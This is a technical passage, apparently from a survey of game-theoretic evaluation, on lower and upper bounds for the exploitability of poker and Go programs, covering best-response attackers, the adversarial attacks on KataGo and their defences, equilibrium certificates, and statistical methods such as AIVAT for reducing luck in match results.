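Lisý and Bowling tested four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, all based on abstractions that merge similar hands. They also tested a program that kept all hands separate but considered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The table shows how much local best response won, in mb/g, when it could choose from 56 bet sizes. In the last column, it only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

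| Program | Betting from the first round | Betting from the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| All hands separate, four actions | 1,607 | 2,403 |

After allowing for luck, Lisý and Bowling estimated the exploitability of each competition program at more than 3,180 mb/g, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 mb/g. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 competition, where each match among the top three had a margin of less than 24 mb/g.

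Local best response did better when it waited because it looks only one step ahead and so bets too early. For example, against a program that always calls, with 200 big blinds each, the best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if later cards could reduce it, and earns 34. If it has to wait until the third round, it earns 49.

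Most of the losses came from merging hands rather than from leaving out bet sizes. The attacker still won between 2,597 and 4,040 mb/g from the four competition programs when it used only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which the programs' abstractions almost always included.

The same four actions gave a misleading result against the program that kept all hands separate. Local best response lost 536 mb/g, which made the program look unbeatable, although an exact best response limited to these actions would have won 90 mb/g. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 mb/g, more than it would win against a program that always folds.

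In 2017, the developers of DeepStack, a no-limit poker program that recalculates its strategy during each hand, reported that local best response lost to it by more than 350 mb/g. DeepStack evidently lacked the weaknesses that the method had easily found in older programs. But its true exploitability could have been large, because local best response can lose to an exploitable program.

### Training an opponent

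Local best response relies on a poker-specific assumption that the players will check or call for the rest of the hand. Timbers and colleagues replaced this assumption with a neural network trained for the particular opponent. Once one player's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the other player's environment, like the dice in backgammon. Finding a best response is then a single-agent learning problem, and a perfect solution is an exact best response.

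Their attacker, ISMCTS-BR, combines the network with a tree search. Before each move it runs many simulations:

1. Draw hidden cards for the opponent, using probabilities worked out from the opponent's known strategy and its actions so far.
2. Play forward from the current situation. Draw the opponent's moves from its fixed strategy, and choose the attacker's moves by favouring those that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
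3. On reaching a new situation, use the network's estimate of the final payoff and add the situation to the search tree.

The attacker then chooses its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. After each game, training adjusts the network to predict the result and the moves the search rated highest. Each experiment used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips.

In the version published at IJCAI 2022, Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker in games small enough to compute an exact best response. They made beatable opponents by stopping an equilibrium-finding algorithm after ten iterations. In versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard, the attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the exact best response would have won.

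They also compared it with local best response on simple programs for limit hold'em, where exact values are available. The table gives the winnings in mb/g. Timbers and colleagues report the sum over the two seats, so the figures here are half of theirs.

| Program | Local best response | Trained attacker | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,155 | 1,135 | 1,165 |
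| Plays at random | 2,845 | 3,980 | 4,400 |

Local best response does slightly better than the trained attacker against the program that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right. Against the random player that assumption is wrong, and local best response finds only 65% of the weakness, while the trained attacker finds 90%.

An early version of the paper, first posted in 2020, gives the same exact values and the same figures for local best response, but quite different figures for the trained attacker. In that version, the attacker found only 69% of the exploitability of the program that always calls, and 99% of the random player's. By 2022 these figures were 97% and 90%. Two versions of one method can therefore produce quite different lower bounds, even against opponents that ignore their cards. The early version describes the game as no-limit hold'em,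 but the exact values are those for limit hold'em.

In the 2022 version's no-limit hold'em experiments, the trained attacker won 49.7 big blinds per hand against a program that always calls, while local best response won 49.0. Against a program that calls or raises with equal probability, the attacker won 47.9 and local best response won 24.4.

### Depth-limited responses

A trained attacker has to be retrained for every new opponent. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) avoids this by training one network per game. The network estimates what each hand is worth if both players play optimally from then on. The attacker searches a few actions ahead using the opponent's actual strategy, and uses the network's estimates beyond that point. It then moves and searches again from the new situation.

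The network assumes optimal play, which is wrong for the opponents the attacker is meant to exploit, but the assumption makes the attacker cautious. Milec and colleagues prove that with an exact network, the attacker earns at least the game value against the opponent it is responding to. Local best response has no such guarantee. In tests in Leduc poker, local best response stopped making a profit once the equilibrium-finding algorithm had run for 34 iterations, while the depth-limited attacker never fell below the game value.

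Looking further ahead usually helps. Against a random player in Leduc poker, the depth-limited attacker won 74% of the possible amount when it looked one action ahead and 97% when it looked five ahead. Occasionally a deeper search did worse, because it exploited an early mistake and so missed a part of the game where the opponent would have made a much larger one.

All three methods have played against Slumbot. The table shows their winnings in mb/g.

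| Attacker | Slumbot strategy | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes in all rounds | 2016 competition | 763 |
| Local best response, four actions, waiting two rounds | 2016 competition | 4,020 |
| Trained attacker | Later files | 1,259 |
| Local best response, four actions | Later files | 1,388 |
| Depth-limited response, four actions | Later files | 1,774 |

Slumbot's author told Milec and colleagues that the strategy they received was different from the one in the 2016 tests but the same as the one Timbers and colleagues had used. Waiting two rounds no longer helped local best response against this newer strategy. It may be less exploitable than the old one, but we can't conclude that from the table, since it might have a weakness that none of the three attackers found. The best available lower bound on its exploitability is 1,774 mb/g, more than twice the loss from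 always folding.

### The attacks on KataGo

Poker programs based on abstractions have an obvious source of error. KataGo, the superhuman Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked in 2022, did not have this source of error.

Wang and colleagues trained their attackers with a modified version of KataGo's training method. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, whereas a program in ordinary self-play learns from the moves of both sides. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and first played early, weak versions of KataGo, moving on to stronger ones as it began to win.

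Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, apparently treating the game as won. The attacker also passed, which ended the game, and the attacker won under the scoring rules.

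Some Go players disputed that this counted as beating KataGo, because they felt the attacker had exploited the scoring rules rather than outplayed the program. When humans finish a game, they agree which stones are dead (unable to avoid capture) and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily under that custom. The tests used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for areas that contained the attacker's dead stones.

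Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass in a more human way. In a LessWrong discussion of the attack, one commenter pointed out that KataGo's training rules, unlike plain Tromp-Taylor, do not always require a player to capture dead stones, but the tests included this modification. The modification removes stones only from areas so secure that their owner could pass every turn and still keep them, and KataGo had passed before making its areas that secure.

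So KataGo did lose under rules it had trained on. But the objection is partly right, because the attack revealed a mistake about when to stop playing rather than a weakness in fighting over the board. The 2022 workshop version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, contained only this attack.

A second attack avoids the dispute. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that the program could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. A new attacker, trained against the altered program for 2,223 GPU-days, learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. It won all 1,048 games against the altered KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. With the same amount of search, the original KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to this attacker, which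 did not use the passing trick.

Both attackers are poor Go players. One of the researchers, a novice, beat each of them. The second attacker also played over 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. Wang and colleagues consider the attackers' poor play essential to the result. An attacker that loses to novices can't be beating KataGo by being better at Go overall, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

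People can also exploit the weakness. After studying the attacker's games, a researcher who is an expert player won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The computer attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

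KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before. More search lowered the attacker's win rate slowly, to 82% when KataGo searched a million positions per move and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake and let it search a billion positions from each, but it still chose a losing move every time.

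Timbers and colleagues attacked Go programs at about the same time and found that the result can depend heavily on the attacker's training. Their first attackers won about 20% of games against one version of AlphaZero, the program whose design KataGo follows, and 40% against another. They concluded that the first version was less exploitable, but neither win rate is above one half, so neither gives a positive lower bound on exploitability. When they trained an attacker against AlphaZero with very little search and then gradually increased the search, the attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph of these results as showing 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero searching 800 positions.

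### Testing defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions containing the ring pattern. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The table shows some of the results. The last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

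| Defence | Attack | Positions searched by defender | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
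| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, a mistake an amateur would not make. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more, but some of the ring attacks still won more than half their games when it searched 65,536 positions.

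After each round of the nine-round defence, KataGo could beat that round's attacker and all the earlier ones, provided it searched at least 16 positions per move. But it did not learn a general rule about rings, and it lost to the new attackers, which used rings of slightly different shapes with different stones inside. Human players find all of these rings about equally easy to handle.

This defence also appears to have somewhat weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the final defended version in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions.

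The third defence tested whether KataGo's convolutional neural network was at fault. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might misevaluate a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players but also lost to the ring attack. This leaves self-play training as a likely cause, although a larger transformer or some other design might still help.

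*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network and reports that this reduced the original ring attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%. It leaves other attacks to future work. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attacker is easy, but that the defence can fail as soon as someone trains a new attacker. The 24% therefore measures resistance to one known opponent and is weak evidence about the worst case.

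Tseng and colleagues think that a defender might succeed by training against a large enough variety of attacks. The obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They also suggest, but did not test, training methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as the one used to train DeepNash, which plays the hidden-information board game Stratego. Another option is to keep updating the defender as it plays. All the attacks described here rely on the defender's strategy staying fixed, so a defender that learned from its losses could stop repeating them.

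### How much effort an attack takes

Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find, so Timbers and colleagues also look at how long their attacker needs to train. In Leduc poker, a program that always folds has an exploitability of 1 and a rough equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 1.01, but their attacker took longer to learn to beat the equilibrium strategy.

Tseng and colleagues define an agent's *training-compute robustness* as the smallest amount of computing needed to train an attacker that wins at least a given share of games, without using more computing per move than the agent. Dividing this by the computing used to train the agent gives a relative figure. At a win rate of 50%, the relative figure cannot exceed 1, because anyone could repeat the agent's training and break even against it on average. If the attacker can copy the agent's network, the figure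 is zero.

Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the training needed to beat a system. Wang and colleagues' ring attack shows that training an attacker to beat the 2022 KataGo takes at most 14% of KataGo's own training, but a better method might need far less. A failed attack proves nothing, since it may only mean that the attacker's training got stuck. Tseng and colleagues saw this during the nine rounds, when some intermediate defenders seemed hard to beat until the final attacker beat them all.

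The compute an attack needs also depends on what the attacker starts with. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of these had gone into an earlier attacker that it built on. The extra training took only 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of KataGo's own. Similarly, the attack on the transformer program used 467% of the defender's training compute in total, but only about 73% if the original ring attacker was already available. A human expert who has seen the ring attack can use it without any computing.

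Measured this way, some of the defences helped. The new attacker trained against the nine-round defender won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, even after 1,401 GPU-days of training. The original ring attacker had won 97% against undefended KataGo at that setting. However, the attacker from the final round still won 59% against the defended program, also at that setting, so the improvement against one attacker did not carry over to another.

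For this reason, Tseng and colleagues also measure inference-compute robustness, which is how quickly an agent's results improve as it gets more time to search. Their baseline is how quickly the agent improves against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Against the strongest ring attackers, all the defended programs improved more slowly than this baseline.

Their third standard, human robustness, requires no computing budget. An agent fails it if there are moments when an ordinary skilled player could take over and consistently get a much better result. All the defended programs fail, since an amateur can avoid the losing moves almost every time. The standard is useful for systems that replace people because it identifies kinds of failure that a person would not have introduced, but it does not detect weaknesses that humans share.

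### Attackers in newer work

Researchers also use learned attackers to improve agents during training. *ApproxED* (2023) trains best responders for games with continuous actions, such as choosing a price or a direction, and adjusts the players' strategies to reduce what the responders gain. If the responders' gains fall, the strategies may have become less exploitable, or the responders may have become worse at finding weaknesses. Training a new attacker against the final strategies can help distinguish these two cases.

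Training an attacker takes a lot of computation, so some methods look for weak points directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied settings in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent or relying on a particular type of network. This is faster, but a failure in a chosen setting gives a lower bound on exploitability in the full game only if an opponent can also steer the agent into that setting without giving up too much payoff.

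A trained attacker can still reveal differences that ordinary matches miss. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) studies a two-player card game and reports that agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against a trained best responder. The paper attributes the greater robustness to search during play, even though the search method has no theoretical guarantee for games with hidden information. However, only one attacker was trained against each defence, so some of the 28-point gap may reflect how well each attacker's training happened to go.

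## What can be guaranteed when no exact calculation is possible

A successful attack proves that a strategy's guaranteed payoff is no higher than its payoff against that attack, but a failed attack does not prove that the strategy is safe. Proving safety requires showing that the payoff cannot fall below some level against any opponent, including untested ones. If an exact best response cannot be computed, the proof needs a calculation that may overestimate how far an opponent can lower the payoff but never underestimates it.

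### Giving the opponent too much

One way to bound an opponent's winnings is to calculate how much they could win if they saw the hidden information. If an opponent who sees every card wins at most 0.3 per game, an opponent who follows the rules can't win more. This is easier than the exact calculation because the program can find the opponent's best play for each deal separately.

The one-card poker player from the earlier best-response example always bets the king, always checks the queen and bluffs with the jack half the time. An exact best response wins 2/18 of a chip per hand, so the first player's guaranteed payoff is −2/18. If the second player can see both cards, it calls a bet with the queen when the first player holds the jack and folds when the first player holds the king. This raises its winnings to 5/18, which gives a valid but lower floor of −5/18 for the first player. Since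 the game value is −1/18, this floor shows only that the strategy's exploitability is at most 4/18. The actual exploitability is 1/18.

The floor can be loose even for a perfect strategy. If the first player bluffs with the jack a third of the time, its exploitability is 0, but an opponent who sees both cards still wins 4/18. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who sees the other player's action wins every round, so every strategy has the same uninformative floor of −1.

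With several opponents, a program can assume that they share their hidden cards. This avoids the hard problem of planning for teammates who know different things, but it again lowers the payoff that can be guaranteed.

### Searching only part of the tree

A program can also leave part of the game unsearched and assume the worst possible payoffs there. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) uses this idea to produce certificates, each consisting of a partly searched game tree and a pair of strategies. Anyone can check a certificate without searching the rest of the tree.

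The method needs a lower and an upper bound on the payoffs in each unsearched part. Suppose the first player chooses between A and B. The program has searched A and found it is worth 0.2 to the first player. It has not searched B, but the rules imply that every payoff there is between −1 and 0.1. The first player should choose A whatever B contains, so the program has solved the game without searching B. If payoffs in B could instead be as high as 0.5, the game value would be between 0.2 and 0.5, and choosing A would be exploitable for at most 0.3.

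For a two-player zero-sum game, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Solve the partly searched game with every unsearched part paying the first player its lower bound. The first player's optimal strategy guarantees the resulting value, L, in the real game.
2. Solve it again with every unsearched part paying the first player its upper bound. The second player's optimal strategy holds the first player to the resulting value, U.
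3. Stop if U − L is small enough. The game value is between L and U, and the exploitabilities of the two strategies add up to at most U − L.
4. Otherwise, find the unsearched positions that the players would reach if each were optimistic about the unsearched parts. Search one step further from those positions and start again.

The strategies can do anything in the unsearched parts, because the bounds already allow for the worst outcome there.

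Zhang and Sandholm ran the algorithm until U and L were equal, which proves that both strategies are unexploitable. The table shows how much of each game the algorithm searched, and how much remained after they removed positions unnecessary for the proof.

| Game | Positions in the full game | Searched | Needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, six cards, second player sees each bid | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
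| Goofspiel, six cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, five cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 card ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

This version of Leduc poker allows unlimited raises, so the full game is infinite. The counts in the table include only positions with up to 12 raises in a row, and the algorithm did not have to search beyond them.

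The savings are largest when no information is hidden. If such a game also has no chance events and the players alternate moves, it has a certificate roughly the square root of its size, which is still far too large for many games. A game with 10¹⁶⁰ end points would need a certificate with about 10⁸⁰.

Some games with hidden information have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm prove this for matching pennies played over many rounds, where the second player sees the first player's choice after each round but the first player never sees the second's. Any certificate with a small error must contain nearly the whole game tree. Intuitively, a player has to stay unpredictable after almost every sequence of choices, so the program can leave out little of the tree.

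Even if a small certificate exists, finding it can be hard. When the program can learn about a game only by exploring it, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the smallest certificate, because the program may explore every other part of the game before the part the certificate needs.

The method is also less useful for checking a strategy that someone else has trained. The algorithm chooses strategies that avoid most of the tree, but a neural network may give every action some probability. Each unsearched part of the tree that play could reach loosens the bound.

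### Games known only through a simulator

The basic algorithm requires access to any position and to the probability of every chance event. Many simulators only allow play from the start and sample chance events without providing their probabilities. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends certificates to this setting.

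Their program builds its tree from the games it has played and estimates each chance event's probabilities from how often it has seen each outcome. To allow for errors in these estimates, it widens the payoff bounds at each chance event by the range of possible payoffs multiplied by

√[ (k ln 2 + ln(t² × C × n)) / (2m) ]

Here k is the number of outcomes of the event, m is the number of times the program has seen the event, t is the number of games played, C is the number of chance events in the tree, and n is the number of players. After t games, all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2/t².

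For a coin toss seen 10,000 times in 100,000 two-player games, with 100 chance events in the tree, the formula gives about 0.039. If payoffs run from −10 to 10, the program must lower its floor by about 0.77 when it reaches this toss. The correction shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many games. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can do substantially better in general.

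In tests on a Goofspiel game with 54,421 positions and a Leduc game with 166,366, the method proved a nontrivial limit on exploitability after playing fewer games than there were positions. "Nontrivial" here means only that the limit was below the full payoff range, which was 20 in Goofspiel. A developer would need a much lower limit to call a strategy safe.

One version of the algorithm also works for general-sum games with several players, where it limits how much each player could gain by switching strategy while the others keep to the agreed plan. As Aumann's game showed, limiting this gain does not guarantee a player's payoff if the others depart from the plan.

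### Security levels from learned value functions

Reinforcement-learning programs often produce a number that looks like a guarantee. In Q-learning, a program estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. It updates these estimates, called Q-values, as it plays and ends up choosing the action with the highest one. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (Anderson, Darken and Hespanha, 2025) studies games with no hidden information in which only one player acts at a time. In these games, if the Q-values are consistent with one another in every situation, the highest Q-value at the start is the player's security level, and the learned policy guarantees it.

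In a large game, the program has to stop after exploring only some situations. Suppose the opponent has two possible replies to the agent's move. The program has learned that the agent loses 1 if the opponent chooses the first. It has never tried the second, so its estimate is still the initial 0, and in training the opponent keeps choosing the first. The Q-values then imply that the agent can lose at most 1 here. If the agent would actually lose 10 after the second reply, a new opponent can choose it and win far more than the Q-values imply.

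This problem arises because an opponent can take the game into situations the player has not explored. Without an opponent, a player that follows its learned policy stays in situations it has explored, so its Q-values correctly predict its reward even if a better policy exists.

Anderson and colleagues propose training the agent against a list of policies that the developer wants it to withstand. The program plays its current policy against each of them in turn and against itself. It stops only when it reaches no new situations and its Q-values no longer change. The final Q-value is then a valid lower bound on the agent's performance against every policy on the list.

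The test used a scenario with about a billion situations in Atlatl, a war game on a hexagonal grid. The list contained 16 policies written by people. With the remedy, neither side's learned policy earned less than its Q-value against any of the 16, whereas the red side's had fallen short against some of them without it. Training took about 500,000 games, or roughly 20 minutes at the reported speed.

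The protected policies tended to have more conservative Q-values than policies trained for longer without the list. The floor also covers only the sixteen listed opponents. An unlisted opponent could lead the game into unexplored situations, so the Q-value is still not a full security level.

### When the baseline is unknown

Exploitability depends on the game value as well as the payoff a strategy guarantees, so a developer who knows only a floor on the payoff cannot determine how exploitable the strategy is. A certificate helps by giving a range for the game value. If a strategy guarantees −0.1 and the value is between −0.1 and 0.3, the strategy is exploitable for at most 0.4.

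If the value of the game is not known exactly, the developer has to estimate it and add the estimate's possible error to the result. Li and Huang do this in small games, where a solver can estimate the value very accurately. In a large game, a developer might use the average result of a strong program playing itself, but the error in this average has no known limit.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the developer can avoid calculating the game values by testing the agent in both seats, because the two values sum to zero. In a general-sum game, the total of the two security levels is not known in advance, so the developer has to calculate them. In Aumann's game, for example, a player who mixes half and half guarantees 2 in either seat, for a total of 4. The security levels are 3 each, so the player could have guaranteed a total of 6.

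Three-player games have the same difficulty even if the payoffs always sum to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player differs from the other two, that player loses 2 and the others win 1 each. If all three match, everyone gets 0. By choosing at random, a player can guarantee an average of −1 but no better, because the other two may both choose the same side. The three security levels therefore sum to −3. A developer who rotated an agent through all three seats and used zero as the baseline would wrongly conclude that a perfect maximin player was exploitable for 1 per game.

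A developer who cannot calculate these baselines can still use a relative standard like prime-safety, which compares the agent only with its own starting strategy.

### How many games a measurement needs

All measurements from actual play are subject to luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from the true expected payoff. For n independent games with payoffs between a and b, the probability of an error of at least e is at most

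2 × exp(−2ne² / (b − a)²)

If payoffs are between −1 and 1, then b − a = 2. For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the developer needs 2 × exp(−0.00125n) to be at most 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln(40)/0.00125, or about 2,950 games. Halving the error to 0.025 takes four times as many games, about 11,800.

If an attacker averages 0.94 over 2,950 games against a Go program, we can say with 95% confidence that the program's exploitability is at least 0.89. The developer has to choose the attacker before these games begin, because the attacker with the best results out of many tends to be one that got lucky.

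These games don't measure how well the program plays against opponents it has not met. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents and trained attackers suggests that an agent could draw all 2,950 games with one opponent and lose every game to another. The inequality limits the error in one average, but a guaranteed payoff is the lowest of the average payoffs against each opponent.

In a tiny game, a developer could test a player against every pure strategy an opponent might use, which is enough because some pure strategy is always a best response. One-card poker has 64 pure strategies for each player. With payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, about 6,300 games against each would give 95% confidence that all 64 estimated average payoffs are within 0.05 of their true values. The number of games needed per opponent grows slowly as the number of opponents increases, but larger games have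 far too many opponents to test. A player with 144 information sets and two actions at each has about 2 × 10⁴³ pure strategies.

### Removing luck from the results

Poker needs many more games because its payoffs vary widely. In two-player no-limit hold'em with 200 big blinds each, a player can win or lose 200 in one hand. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 118 million hands for an error of 0.05 big blinds, or 50 mb/g. Most pots are much smaller than the maximum payoffs used in the inequality, but real matches are still very noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 90 mb/g, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

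AIVAT reduces the noise by correcting each result for luck. For every chance event, it adds

expected value before the event − estimated value after the event

Suppose a player is equally likely to get a good card, which the evaluator estimates is worth 3 chips, or a bad card, which it estimates is worth −1. The average of these estimates is 1, so AIVAT subtracts 2 from the player's result after a good card and adds 2 after a bad one. If the player wins 4 chips with the good card and loses 1 with the bad card, the corrected results are 2 and 1. The average result is still 1.5, but the gap between the two results shrinks from 5 chips to 1.

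The correction averages zero even if the estimates are wrong, because the evaluator knows the true probability of each card. If the estimates are poor, the correction only removes less noise. AIVAT applies the same correction to the agent's own random choices, such as whether to bluff. This requires knowing the agent's action probabilities. It also averages over the other cards the agent could have held while betting the same way, since the opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same.

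Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT can reduce the number of no-limit hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar result: over a million hands of self-play, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands are needed.

The evaluator must choose the value estimates before seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) instead adjusted the estimates using the results of 10,000 published hands played by the poker program Pluribus and 13 professionals. When they minimised the variation in those hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mb/g, which is impossible because players can only win chips that others lose. With other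 adjustments, they could make any player appear to be a highly significant winner or loser.

Kim and Sandholm also found that giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates could reduce the number of hands needed by up to another 43%, but the weighted average may be biased.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for a number of games fixed beforehand. Evaluators rarely know in advance how many games a comparison will take, so they are tempted to check the results after each game and stop once they look significant. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated 2,000 evaluations of agents whose true average was zero. An evaluator who checked an ordinary interval after every hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th, wrongly declared a difference in 61% of them.

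AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with 95% probability, so the evaluator can stop at any time. The value estimates can also improve during the evaluation, as long as the estimates for each hand use only data from earlier hands. In a test in Leduc poker, reaching an error of 0.1 chips took a median of 2,280 hands when the estimates were continually updated, compared with 3,078 when they were fixed at the start.

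Li and colleagues applied the method to 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, played by 15 configurations of language-model agents against the same opponent. AIVAT reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. The savings in hands depended heavily on the type of confidence sequence:

| | Asymptotic | Finite-sample |
|---|---|---|
| When the 95% guarantee applies | In the limit of many hands | After any number of hands |
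| Hands needed without AIVAT, relative to with it | 74 times as many | 1.37 times as many |

Both figures are medians for an error of one big blind per hand. That is a very loose target, since a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand. For an error of half a big blind, the asymptotic version needed a median of 56.5 hands. An error of 0.05, small enough to detect the margin a good professional aims for, would take more than 5,600 hands, over a hundred times as many.

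The finite-sample version saves little because it has to allow for rare, large payoffs that have not yet occurred. If payoffs can range from −B to B, its margin of error after t hands is at least 4B × ln(40)/t at 95% confidence, however little the results vary. With B = 200 big blinds, reducing the margin to one big blind takes at least 2,951 hands.

The rules guarantee the limit of 200 only for the original payoffs. AIVAT's corrections could push a result beyond it, so Li and colleagues do not claim an exact guarantee for the corrected hold'em results. They did prove a limit of 117 chips for Leduc poker, where the exact margin of error after 4,000 hands was 0.435 chips.

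The asymptotic version is much faster, but its error rate can exceed the nominal 5%. In the simulation with no true difference, it wrongly declared a difference in 10.4% of evaluations within 5,000 hands. An evaluator could use it to screen agents quickly, then confirm important results with a longer test.

Both versions assume that the hands are independent and that the agent and its opponent keep the same strategies throughout. The evaluator must also know the exact probability of every card and agent action that AIVAT corrects for, and must decide before seeing the outcome whether to make each correction. An agent that learns from hand to hand has no single average payoff to estimate, so neither interval applies.
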